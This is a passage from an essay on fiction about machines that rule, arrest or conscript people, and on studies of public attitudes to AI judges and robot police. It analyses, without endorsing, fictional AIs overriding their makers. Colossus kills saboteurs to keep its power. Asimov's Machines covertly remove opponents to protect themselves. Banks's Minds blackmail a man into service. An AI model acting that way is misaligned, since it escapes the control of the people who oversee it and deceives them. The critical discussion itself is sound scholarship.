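Colossus then has Forbin watched day and night, because he knows more than anyone else about how to harm it and because it wants his help. Forbin persuades it that he needs privacy with a mistress, and it allows him four nights a week. The mistress is a colleague, Cleo Markham, who carries messages between him and the other scientists. Two programmers try to overload the computer, and Colossus has them shot. Engineers secretly try to disable the missiles during maintenance. Colossus broadcasts to the world: "The object in constructing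 me was to prevent war. This object is attained." Later in the broadcast it announces that it has noticed the sabotage, and it blows up two of the missiles in their silos.

Colossus's claim to have prevented war is accurate, since nations cannot fight if a computer will destroy the cities of any that try. The American government reasoned in almost the same way when it built Colossus to keep the peace by threatening the Soviet Union, and Colossus has extended the threat to the United States. But the argument has a false premise, that peace is worth having whatever enforces it. The Americans wanted peace partly so that they could go on governing themselves, and this was so obvious to them that they left it out of the machine's instructions.

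Colossus kills thousands of people but conveniently does not count their deaths as war, since it is enforcing its orders rather than fighting another state. Scott and Yampolskiy similarly list the film's mental, emotional, social and cultural damage but no physical damage. They also say that Colossus imprisons humanity, but this is a loose description, because Forbin is the only person it detains in the ordinary sense. Everyone else can presumably come and go as long as they obey.

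Some people seem content with Colossus's rule. CrimeReads points out a boy in the crowd at one of the computer's announcements wearing a T-shirt with the Colossus logo, a stylised eye, so somebody must be making and selling them. But Forbin answers "Never!" when Colossus predicts that he will come to love it.

### VIKI's curfew

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) takes little from Asimov's book of the same name except his laws. In Chicago in 2035, US Robotics sells a new household robot that gets its updates from VIKI, the company's central computer. One night the robots enforce a curfew, ordering people home and attacking those who resist.

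VIKI explains its reasoning to Del Spooner, a detective who distrusts robots. The laws require it to keep people safe, but people fight wars and poison the planet, so they can't be trusted with their own survival. "To protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed," it says. People must also lose some freedoms, and the curfew detains an entire city for its own protection.

VIKI's false premise is about the content of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure *a* human being. VIKI replaces the individual with humanity as a whole, which allows it to sacrifice some people to save others. Asimov had made a similar substitution in "The Evitable Conflict", with a much happier result. When the new robots attack Spooner in the film, older robots with the same three laws but no connection to VIKI defend him.

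Spooner distrusts robots because of how one chose whom to rescue after a road accident. He and a twelve-year-old girl were trapped in separate cars at the bottom of a river. The robot calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and she had 11 per cent, so it saved him. A rescuer who multiplied each chance by the value of the life would have tried to save the girl only if her life counted for more than about four times as much as Spooner's. Spooner thinks that any human being would have tried to save her. He may be wrong about that, but VIKI's plan applies the same kind of calculation to the whole species and ignores what the people concerned would choose.

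### Multivac and the wrong Manners

Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) appeared two years after Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", in which police also arrest people for predicted crimes. Multivac, the giant computer that chooses the voter in "Franchise", now holds the personal details of every adult and gives officials a daily list of probable crimes. The officials warn or watch the likely offenders, and murder has almost disappeared.

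One day the list includes a crime so serious that the officials keep its nature secret. They put Joseph Manners, the man expected to commit it, under house arrest. Like Kafka's Josef K., Manners doesn't know what he is suspected of, and neither do the men guarding him. After the arrest, the probability of the crime rises instead of falling.

The officials have confined the wrong member of the family. Multivac keeps no separate file on children, so the forecast for Manners also covers his sixteen-year-old son, Ben, who is free to leave the house. Ben wants to help his father and asks Multivac how, as anyone in his world would. It gives him directions that lead to a lever inside the computer. The crime on the list is the destruction of Multivac, and the officials reach Ben just in time.

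This arrest goes wrong at a different step from the others. The officials assume that confining the person named in a forecast makes the crime less likely, but here it gives Ben his only reason to go near the lever. A forecaster could in principle allow for the effects of its own forecasts, but that would not protect Manners if the forecaster wanted the crime to happen, as Multivac does. Multivac has carried everybody's troubles for too long, and when an official asks at the end what it wants for itself, it answers, "I want to die."

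The story is therefore an awkward example of machine rule. Multivac doesn't enjoy its power or try to keep it. Human officials order the arrest and could release Manners whenever they liked, whereas nobody could free the people held by Colossus or the humanoids. The officials do what Multivac wants because they have stopped asking whether its forecasts should lead to arrests.

### Revolt and obedience

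Many people who worry about AI dislike being associated with such stories. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) complains that skeptics of AI risk often attack film plots instead of the researchers' arguments. In *The Terminator* a malevolent computer hunts people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity, although a body produces only about as much as a potato. Eden thinks it irrational to expect a machine to develop human traits such as hatred for no reason. He thinks serious accounts of the danger describe a powerful system that pursues some goal, indifferent to what happens to people.

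Plots are also weak evidence because a writer can make a machine draw any conclusion the story needs. Williamson's humanoids show that a particular conclusion follows from a particular order, but not how likely anyone is to give such an order or to build a machine that would follow it that far. Counting such stories would not help, because each writer has read the earlier ones.

The usual reply is that these machines are not rebels. The humanoids feel no malice or anger and continue to serve people dinner. Colossus prevents war, as it was built to do. Eden allows for this reply, since he grants that some science fiction has contributed a great deal to the understanding of AI and its risks, and he praises *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* for their subtler machines.

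The reply works better for some of the machines than for others, and poorly for VIKI, which rewrites its law before applying it. Multivac plots against the officials it serves, though only to destroy itself. Even the humanoids don't perfectly match Eden's indifferent machine, because they pay people constant attention and are indifferent only to what people want.

The reply also depends on what obedience means. The humanoids obey a directive that Sledge wrote decades earlier, and to carry it out they overrule everyone now alive, including Sledge. To Underhill, who keeps ordering one of them out of his house, this looks much like a revolt. Sledge could have corrected his mistake if he had built machines that obeyed living people instead, but he had a reason not to. Politicians and soldiers on his ruined planet had wanted robots without restrictions so that they could loot other worlds, and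 if he had been able to change the directive later, they might have changed it too.

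## Hope for impartial authority: robots as trusted police

Sledge put his directive beyond anyone's reach because he did not trust the people who might change it. Some writers want machines in charge for the same reason. A robot policeman cannot be bribed, has no family to threaten, and does not hate a rival community. If its orders can't be changed, nobody can use it against their enemies. These writers see the machine's indifference, which frightens many other writers, as its main advantage.

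### Klaatu's police force

The best-known statement of this hope is a speech at the end of Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951). Klaatu, a courteous visitor who looks human, lands a flying saucer in Washington with a huge silver robot called Gort. A nervous soldier shoots and wounds Klaatu. He asks for a meeting of the world's leaders, but they can't agree on where to hold it. He then escapes from hospital and persuades a famous scientist to call a meeting of scientists instead. Soldiers shoot him again, this time fatally, but Gort revives him for long enough to address the scientists beside the ship.

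In *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still Part I*, Kozlovic (2013) quotes most of Klaatu's farewell speech. Klaatu says that Earth will soon put atomic power into spaceships, so its quarrels have become dangerous to other planets. People on Earth already accept that laws need policemen. The other planets apply the same principle, but their policemen are robots, which patrol in ships like Klaatu's. In matters of aggression the robots have absolute power over the people who built them, and "This power cannot be revoked." They act automatically at the first signs of violence, according to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *my favorite farewell speech* (2013). The planets have therefore given up their weapons and armies. Klaatu claims only that the system works, not that it is perfect. Earth can join it, or carry on as before and face destruction.

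The argument depends on the robots' power being irrevocable. Suppose two planets disarm and rely on robots that either of them could switch off. Each worries that the other will do so just before attacking, so each hides a few weapons and soon discovers that the other is hiding some too. If neither planet can switch the robots off, they don't need the weapons. The robots also have to act automatically, because someone could bribe or frighten a human in the loop.

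TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* describes the robots as acting impartially against aggression. That is a fair description of how they treat planets, but if one government on Earth attacks other planets, the robots will burn the whole Earth, including the people who opposed that government.

Kozlovic collects critics' conflicting verdicts on the speech. John Brosnan thought that entrusting basic human rights to a machine "smacks of totalitarianism", and Cynthia Hendershot called the result an interplanetary police state. Phillip Gianos read Klaatu's answer as that of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wanted a state strong enough to make everyone keep the peace. Mick Broderick suggested that the ultimatum could stand for American foreign policy just after the Second World War, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and had shown that it would use it.

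Kozlovic thinks Brosnan overstates his case. The planets chose their robots deliberately, and Klaatu insists that how Earth runs its own affairs is no concern of his. This is a reasonable defence of the arrangement among Klaatu's own people, or at least among the generation that agreed to it, but it is weak when applied to Earth, whose people have little choice if they must accept or die. Somebody must also have defined aggression for the robots, and Sheckley's engineers had great trouble defining murder for their machines.

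One scene casts doubt on the idea that nobody can stop the robots. After the second shooting, Gort kills two guards and advances on Helen Benson, a secretary from the boarding house. She stops him by saying "Klaatu barada nikto", which Klaatu has taught her, without knowing what it means. The film doesn't explain this, but perhaps Klaatu can call off a particular attack without being able to end the robots' general power, much as an officer can order his men to stop firing but cannot abolish the army. If the words work for anyone, an aggressor could also learn them and stop the robots.

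### The robot that people took for a servant

The screenwriter, Edmund North, took the two visitors from Bates's 1940 magazine story *Farewell to the Master*, which has no space police. In the story, Klaatu gives only his own name and that of his robot, Gnut, before a deranged man in a treetop kills him. Gnut then stands motionless for three months. The Smithsonian Institution builds a museum wing around him, and scientists attack him with electric currents, heat, acids and rays until they are sure he can never work again.

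Cliff Sutherland, a press photographer, compares pictures from two successive days and sees that Gnut's foot has moved. He hides in the museum overnight to find out why. Gnut is trying to revive Klaatu with a device he has invented, which rebuilds a living body from a recording of its voice.

The authorities seal Gnut in clear plastic, but he heats himself until it melts. Then he uproots the tree Cliff is sitting in and carries Cliff off on his shoulders, apparently so that the army won't fire. This is the closest the story comes to an arrest, and Cliff is unharmed. Gnut wrecks a tank's gun with one blow but takes no revenge for the murder.

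The new Klaatu lives for only a few minutes because the recording was imperfect. When he mentions Cliff's civilisation "and Gnut's", Cliff adds, "And yours", but Klaatu gently repeats, "And Gnut's." Cliff misses the hint. As Gnut is leaving, Cliff asks him to tell his master that the killing was an accident. Gnut replies that Cliff has misunderstood, and adds, "I am the master."

Everyone on Earth had assumed that the man was in charge and the machine was his attendant, as they would with Earth's own robots, which stand along museum walls and answer visitors' questions. Bates doesn't explain how Gnut's people govern Klaatu's, or whether Klaatu's people ever agreed to it. Still, Gnut seems to be a fond master, since his face twists as if in pain when he learns that this Klaatu is dying too.

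North's script replaces this surprise with something like a contract. His Klaatu explains that people made the robots and gave them their power, much as citizens give power to police. Unlike citizens, who can dismiss a police force, Klaatu's people cannot dismiss the robots. Gort is therefore their master too in matters of violence, which makes North's ending closer to Bates's than it first appears.

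### How Asimov's Machines get rid of opponents

Klaatu's robots rule by open threat, whereas the machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) threaten nobody and rule with hardly anyone realising it.

By 2052 four great computers, called the Machines, manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors in their work. A canal in Mexico is behind schedule, for example, and a food plant in China has been laying off workers. Byerley finds that several of the people and companies affected have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that its members are disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He proposes to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and make future applicants swear that they don't belong to it.

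Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience cannot explain the errors. If a manager always produces a tenth less than his Machine recommends, the Machine will notice and ask him for 1,000 tons of steel when it wants 900, so his disobedience will give the right result. If errors persist, the Machines must intend them. Calvin works out that they are causing just enough trouble to deprive their opponents of influence, with as little harm as possible to anybody.

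The Machines have extended Asimov's First Law from a single human being to humanity. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so they must protect themselves from people who want to get rid of them. VIKI reasons similarly and imposes a curfew, whereas Asimov's Machines only cause a few executives to lose their jobs.

This may not be coercive authority, because nobody uses force on the executives or threatens them. Yet it has an effect that many governments have needed arrests to achieve. It is milder than Byerley's purge but harder to oppose. A manager who lost his post for refusing an oath would know why and could tell the newspapers, whereas one removed by a Machine will probably think he was unlucky, so he has no decision to contest and no one to ask for an explanation.

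Calvin is pleased with all this. She argues that humanity never controlled its own future, because economic and social forces that nobody understood always decided it, and the Machines at least understand those forces. Byerley is horrified at first. An earlier story hints strongly that he is a robot, so a machine may be making the case for human control. Calvin has a point about the past, but depressions and droughts, unlike the Machines, do not single out the people who complain about them.

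### The drone that follows a killer

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined the most attractive society in this tradition, the Culture. It appears in ten books published between 1987 and 2012, spans much of the galaxy, and has no money or poverty. Superintelligent machines called Minds organise it so well that it needs very few laws.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), an official of a cruel foreign empire asks Jernau Gurgeh, a famous game player from the Culture, how his society deals with murderers. Gurgeh replies that a murderer gets a slap-drone, a small floating robot that follows him everywhere and makes sure he doesn't kill again. When the official asks whether that is all, Gurgeh says that the killer won't get invited to many parties.

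A prison sentence stops a murderer from killing people outside, but it also takes away his home, work and company, and many people want it to make him suffer. A slap-drone only stops him from killing, though he loses his privacy because he is never alone. Drones in the Culture are at least as intelligent as people and can tell a murderer from a surgeon, so they avoid the disaster in "Watchbird".

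Banks later made the use of slap-drones look more questionable. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a rich man murders Lededje Y'breq, a young woman he owns as a slave on a planet outside the Culture. The Culture's machines revive her in a new body. When she decides to go home, they suspect that she wants revenge and send a slap-drone with her. She hasn't killed anyone, so the drone, like a pre-emptive arrest, is a response to a predicted murder. No drone follows the man who killed her, because he is outside the Culture's authority.

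The Minds also recruit people by dishonest means. Early in *The Player of Games*, a bad-tempered drone called Mawhrin-Skel tempts Gurgeh to cheat in a match he is already winning, to make his victory perfect. It records his answer and threatens to ruin his reputation unless he gets it reinstated in Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which has supposedly thrown it out. Special Circumstances wants Gurgeh for a mission that will take him away from home for years. He must travel to the empire of Azad and play in a tournament of the enormously complicated game that decides who becomes emperor. He accepts so that he can meet the drone's demand.

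Gurgeh plays so well that he helps to bring down the empire, which is what Special Circumstances wanted. The reader learns only at the end that the fussy little drone that came as his guide was Mawhrin-Skel in disguise. The blackmail was evidently part of the plan. Gurgeh is therefore conscripted in the wider sense, through entrapment, the same method ARIIA uses on Jerry Shaw in *Eagle Eye*.

The Minds' cause is far better than ARIIA's, since Azad is brutal, and Banks plainly likes them. But Klaatu's speech treats incorruptibility and impartiality as the same quality, and in Banks's plot the Minds have only the first. Nobody can bribe or frighten them, yet they have political aims and will deceive a man to achieve them.

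### Doctorow's reply and the power to revoke

In 2004 Ray Bradbury complained that the film-maker Michael Moore had adapted the title of *Fahrenheit 451* for the documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*. The writer Cory Doctorow responded by planning a series of stories that would borrow famous science fiction titles and expose the totalitarian assumptions behind some of the classics. His "I, Robot" appeared in April 2005.

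Cory Doctorow's story "I, Robot" is about Arturo Icaza de Arana-Goldberg, a police detective in a future Toronto who is searching for his missing teenage daughter. He is something of an outcast because his wife has defected to Eurasia, a rival superpower. The law allows only one company to make robots, and only of one type. Doctorow portrays the kind of police state that would be needed to enforce this law.

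One argument against relying on Asimov's laws of robotics is that they protect people only if every robot has them, and a competent engineer could presumably build one without them. A government that wants to guarantee that robots are safe therefore has to stop everyone else from making them, which means inspecting workshops, searching luggage and jailing engineers. The argument concludes that trustworthy machines cannot replace human police, because people would still need the police to keep the machines trustworthy. Klaatu's planets would have the same problem if somebody began secretly building a rival fleet of robots.

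Doctorow's satire takes an extreme case, since governments license aircraft and guard plutonium without becoming police states. But robots would be harder to control because they depend largely on software, which is much easier to copy and alter than plutonium is to make. The easier it is to build an unsafe robot, the more inspectors have to intrude on people's lives.

His argument concerns how people set up such an authority, but it is also unclear how they could end it if it went wrong. Banks offers a partial answer: the Culture's citizens can leave, and a large group did so when the rest voted for a war. Under Klaatu's terms, the people of Earth have nowhere to go. People could perhaps switch off Asimov's Machines, but they would first have to realise that the Machines were ruling them, and then live with the economic collapse that followed.

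Klaatu's planets could have made the robots' power difficult to revoke instead of impossible. If nine planets in ten had to agree before anyone could switch off the robots, a single aggressor could not do it before attacking. But nine planets could still combine against the tenth, and a planet that feared this would want to keep some weapons. Any such rule makes it possible to correct mistakes but gives up some of the security Klaatu promises.

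### Experiments with machine judges

Outside fiction, the hope has had serious supporters for decades. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that law might seem more impartial to ordinary people if computers took over much of the work of judges. He wrote that a computer would give the same result whatever a person's race, wealth or manners, unless somebody programmed it to be biased. In a sceptical article, The Nation (2026) reports that promoters of AI still make this claim about bail and sentencing.

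D'Amato was guessing about the public's reaction. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested it in two experiments on Americans. Each participant read one short account in which a man called John Smith was denied a refund on a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

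| Change in the procedure | First experiment: 1,710 people, all three cases | Second experiment: 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated a machine judge about half a point less fair than a human one. The difference was not significantly larger for manslaughter than for a case about a camera, which is surprising if people mainly want a human judge for moral questions.

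In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised ratings by 0.582, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowered them. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about the same as a human judge who offered neither. That comparison favors the algorithm, however, and participants rated the human higher when both followed the same procedure.

The researchers also estimated what explained the gap in the bail experiment. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 per cent. Whether the judge understood John's point of view accounted for 12 per cent, and whether John felt he had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. These figures rest on strong statistical assumptions that the researchers could not check. If they are roughly right, they support the hope, because making a machine more accurate is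 probably easier than making it sympathetic. But participants had less faith in the algorithm even though the accounts described both judges as highly accurate.

Nobody in these experiments had anything to lose. Chugunova and Luhan, in *Ruled by robots* (2024), instead let participants choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings, and over 60 per cent chose the algorithm. This is weaker support for Klaatu than it appears, because worries about human bias did not explain the choice, and participants later viewed human decisions more favourably. They mostly judged a decision by whether it benefited them financially and matched their own idea of fairness.

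Dividing money is also very different from arresting people. In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), an online experiment on policing by Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, participants thought a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did. The participants did not face a robot that could seize them.

More recent experiments have tested human judges working with AI. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 264 people, found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated a human and an AI working together about the same as a human alone. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement on 7,651 people. In some versions, a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to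 NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers also varied whether the review was thorough or brief.

Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap overall, and a brief review worked as well as a thorough one. The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among black liberals. Chen and his colleagues warn of "human-washing", or using token supervision to make a bad algorithm look respectable. Raymond Sellars does this in the remake of *RoboCop* when he puts a man inside his product.

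The hope therefore has some support outside fiction, but mostly for machines that advise or that a person can overrule. None of these experiments offered people a machine judge whose power nobody could revoke. They also measured whether people find machines fair, not whether they are. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) calls for researchers to compare AI and human judges more often, because the comparison can expose the faults of both.

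Some lawyers would object even to a machine that won the comparison. Paar (2026) argues that making room for AI judges would require radically rethinking what courts are for in a democracy. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that a judge needs a conscience and must be able to see where the legal logic is leading and say, "I cannot do this." The people of Klaatu's planets have deliberately done without such a judge, because a robot that might take pity on an aggressor's planet would not frighten anyone into giving up their weapons.

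## Whether the stories match what writers and the public fear

It is hard to tell from a frightening story who, if anyone, was afraid, though critics often treat such stories as evidence of fear. The writer may have feared robot police or may just have needed a villain. The studio or magazine that paid for the story expected it to sell. The audience enjoyed it, perhaps without believing any of it, just as few readers of detective novels are afraid of country houses, even though many of the murders happen there. Most of the public never saw the story.

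Writers' comments on their own work are a limited guide to the fears behind it. Ted Chiang's remark about capitalism was mostly about other people's fears. Jack Williamson connected his humanoids with the atomic bomb, and only much later with the crib his mother had kept him in. Since Williamson himself took that long to work out what had frightened him, critics who have only the text should be cautious about saying what a writer feared.

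The people who build robots read the same stories differently. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) found that most mentions of fictional robots in computing papers are neutral or utopian. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, describe science fiction as a way to reflect on the present through imagined futures. This is probably true of most science fiction, but people living at the same time can fear different things.

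Some researchers have tried to get beyond single cases by sorting many works at once, and others have asked the public directly.

### Ascher's twenty-eight stories

Ascher's 1962 article lists 28 stories, nearly all about computers, and groups them by theme without giving the number of stories in each. She concluded that some writers expected people's inventions to destroy them, but that more showed people in control and responsible for what the machines did.

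Her examples support this. Of the four stories she discusses under the heading of domination, three raise the danger that machines will attack or enslave people, and the latest of those three dates from 1926. The fourth, "Problem for Emmy" (1952), is about a computer that keeps typing "Who am I?" and, as she describes it, threatens nobody.

Ascher suggested that domination by machines might still disturb the public even if it was not writers' main concern. Her evidence was an editorial in her local newspaper, the *Ithaca Journal*, which reassured uneasy readers that "one can always pull out the plug". The editor presumably believed that some readers needed reassurance, but one editorial cannot show how many did.

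Her selection may also have made writers look calmer than they were. She largely left out robots, and six of the 28 stories had appeared in *Computers and Automation*, the magazine that published her survey. Its readers worked with computers and may have preferred stories in which people were in charge.

Sorting by theme can also hide the use of power. Ascher put "Sam Hall", with its totalitarian government, under social responsibility. She used "Dumb Waiter" (1952) to illustrate the danger of a machine taking instructions literally. In that story, a computer system that runs most of a city obstructs the inhabitants when they try to return three years after a wartime evacuation. In "2066: Election Day" (1956), a computer picks the best-qualified president, but a few men who know how it works can manipulate it to select their candidate. People in all three stories are subject to power that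 works through a machine, but the headings don't show this.

### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works and arranged what they found in four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to the fear that it can turn into:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: they lose their identity |
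| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against them |

Control connects the hopes in these stories to the fears. In *Colossus*, for example, the Americans hope to dominate the Soviet Union but face an uprising when they lose control of their computer.

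The scheme fits other stories of arrest less well. In the remake of *RoboCop*, the robots that patrol Tehran obey the company that owns them and give it dominance. The boy with the kitchen knife is one of the "others" the company gains power over, but the scheme doesn't include a separate fear for people in his position. It mostly treats humanity as one side and the machines as the other, whereas many stories about arrest are about people using machines against other people.

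The 300 works also include non-fiction, so the scheme describes how people imagine AI in general and cannot show whether novelists fear something that engineers and journalists do not.

### Robots sorted by character, job and vocabulary

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, chose 115 fictional AI systems with help from six critics and a writer from the Japanese association of science fiction writers. They scored each system on traits such as friendliness, language and human shape, then grouped similar systems statistically into four types: 46 humanlike characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent cars and aircraft, 25 systems that serve as infrastructure, and 18 unintelligent machines.

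Most of these systems are not very frightening. On a friendliness scale from 0 to 1, the humanlike characters averaged 0.84 and the infrastructure averaged 0.82, although the infrastructure group includes Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The buddies and the unintelligent machines both scored a little under 0.6.

The researchers also recorded what each system does. Military tasks were the most common for the buddies, with eight cases, and facility management was the most common for the infrastructure, with 15. They report no category for policing, detention or conscription. "Facility management" could mean controlling a building's heating or locking its doors.

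The earliest infrastructure AI in the sample dates from 1970, and Osawa and his colleagues suggest that this kind of AI mostly appeared after computers and telecommunications had developed. But Forster's worldwide Machine dates from 1909, and Multivac and Colossus also predate 1970. The sample probably lacks earlier examples because of how the works were chosen.

Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, gave each of 108 robots from 134 films one of seven roles. Theirs is the only one of these studies with a label for security work, "Soldier", which also covers the military. Neither of their two examples belongs to an army in the ordinary sense. The T-1000 is an assassin that spends much of *Terminator 2* disguised as a policeman, and Chappie is a damaged police robot that ends up with a gang.

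They found that 49 of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants stay loyal to their owners. This is good evidence against the idea that robots in films usually rebel. It is less reassuring about robots that have power over other people, because a robot policeman may be loyal to a brutal police force.

Some of the films are about detention, though the roles do not show it. The list includes Howard, the computer that runs an automated prison in *Infinity Chamber* (2016), and Tau, which guards a kidnapped woman in *Tau* (2018).

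In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, published in the journal *M@n@gement*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages that shared vocabulary in 565 pages of synopses of 113 films. They then named the six groups. They called the largest, with 27 per cent of the classified text, "antagonist". It is full of words such as "grab", "shoot", "gun" and "run". It includes the 1987 *RoboCop*, even though Murphy is the hero of that film, and any synopsis of it has to mention a lot of shooting.

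*Eagle Eye* is in a group called "rule", *Colossus* in "institution" and *The Day the Earth Stood Still* in "relationship". Four films about machines with coercive authority are therefore in four different groups. The percentages are also shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more.

*Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, a January 2026 announcement from the University of Tsukuba, describes a study of films, animation, literature and games in which AI appears as a simple tool, a supporter, a partner, or an agent with its own goals. The announcement does not give the number of works studied or include a category for force. The university's Japanese summary adds that portrayals have moved from tools towards equal partners, and that this probably reflects how people have understood and accepted AI.

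Inferring public opinion from fiction requires a large assumption, and the history of these stories doesn't follow a neat pattern. As early as 1940, in Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master", the robot Gnut was the master of his companion, Klaatu.

A machine that arrests or drafts people would end up in very different places in these studies:

| Study | Sample | Where such a machine would go |
|---|---|---|
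| Ascher | 28 stories | Under whichever theme the story illustrates |
| Cave and Dihal | 300 works, including non-fiction | Under dominance or uprising, depending on whether its owners control it |
| Osawa and colleagues | 115 AI systems | In any of four groups, depending on its traits |
| Saffari and colleagues | 108 robots in 134 films | Often under "Soldier" |
| Peiro and colleagues | 113 films | In any of six groups, depending on the words in the synopsis |
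| University of Tsukuba | Films, animation, literature and games | Anywhere from tool to independent agent |

None of them has a separate category for policing, detention or conscription, so none can show how common such stories are or whether they have become more frequent.

### Why counting stories does not measure fear

Even a study with the right categories would have trouble measuring fear, because famous works displace lesser-known ones. Saffari and his colleagues chose films mostly for their current popularity. About a third of the films came from the latest five years, and fewer than 6 per cent from before 1980. Such a sample leaves out magazine stories such as "Watchbird" and "Computers Don't Argue", which depicted the dangers of automated authority decades earlier.

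Osawa and his colleagues avoided some of this by asking experts to look for variety and, when several AI systems resembled one another, to keep the original. This is a sensible way to show the range of ideas in science fiction, but it removes any information about how often each idea appears. A robot policeman copied by a hundred writers would ideally appear in the sample only once.

Drama also needs conflict, and a peaceful patrol by Klaatu's robots would provide little. Suppose a writer believes that nine in ten robot police forces would be fair and the tenth would be a disaster. She will probably write about the tenth, so a researcher who counts her story as a fear will misjudge what she expects.

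However, the conflict does not have to come from the machine. Saffari's films include many loyal robots, and Banks wrote ten books about the Culture in which friendly machines are in charge and the conflict has other sources. Since fiction gives writers a reason to make machines dangerous, a story with trustworthy machines may be better evidence of its writer's opinion than one with dangerous machines.

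The samples also come from few countries. Of Osawa's 115 AI systems, 107 first appeared in Japan or the United States. Saffari's films are nearly all in English, and he and his colleagues regret leaving out Japanese animation. Neither Japan nor the United States currently drafts anyone. South Korea does, but no work in Osawa's sample first appeared there, except possibly two that were released worldwide at once. Stories about machines conscripting people may be rare in these samples partly because few of the writers expected to be drafted.

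### "Scary Robots"

Ascher could only guess what disturbed the public. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, can test part of her guess, at least for the years before ChatGPT. They turned the four hopes and four fears into eight statements, put them to 1,078 people, and weighted the answers to represent the population of the United Kingdom.

The survey's statement about uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those who answered, 44 per cent had come across the idea. People then rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Forty-five per cent were concerned, which the researchers defined as a rating of 1 to 3, and 7 per cent were excited.

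Ascher was right that the idea disturbs many people, or at least it did by then, but other ideas disturbed more of them. Some 51 per cent were concerned that machines might replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising, and just as many were concerned that people might come to prefer AI to human company. The men leaning on their shovels in *Player Piano* are closer to the first of these worries than Colossus is.

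Dominance, supposedly a hope, also worried people. Twice as many were concerned (34 per cent) as excited (17 per cent) by the statement that smarter weapons might strengthen "our military power". Cave and his colleagues suggest that people may not identify with "their" military or feel any control over what it does. If so, their worry resembles Norbert Wiener's, which was more about whoever is using the machine than about the machine itself.

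None of the eight statements mentions arrest, detention or conscription. Someone who feared robot police might well have been concerned about computers "more powerful than us", but so might someone thinking of chess or the stock market.

In the same survey, 61.8 per cent of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to, and others that technology would advance whatever anybody did. Of those who explained their answer, 29.6 per cent said nobody wanted their views. "Who is going to ask me?" one wrote. Several blamed companies or politicians.

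This survey result is weak support at most for the bureaucratic reading, in which the people with power never listen. The survey asked about the direction of a whole industry, while Josef K. and Walter Child want someone to correct a decision about themselves. Few people could expect to influence the development of cars or medicines either.

Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. The most common title, perhaps because of its name, was Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions, while *The Terminator* had two. People can pick up an idea from a film and forget where they got it, so experiments are a better test than surveys of whether films influence them.

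One result is slight evidence against the simple view that these stories shape public fears. Cave and his colleagues found that 39 per cent of people with lower incomes and less education had heard of the uprising story, compared with 47 per cent of others. This surprised them because British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with the robot from *The Terminator*.

### Recent surveys on police, juries and government

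Newer surveys ask about particular uses of AI, and they often find that the public views machines more favourably than the stories do. The best British evidence is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The polling took place in November 2024 on a panel that NatCen, a research organisation, recruits by probability sampling, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Say's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (2025) puts the number of participants at 3,513. Ninety per cent had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18 per cent had heard of the use of AI for welfare benefits. Films have probably also paid far more attention to robot police than to benefits offices.

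*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, a British government report, cites the same survey's finding that 91 per cent thought facial recognition beneficial for policing. An earlier survey, in 2019, found about 70 per cent in favour of its use in criminal investigations. These figures are much higher than we would expect if stories about police machines simply expressed what the public feels about them.

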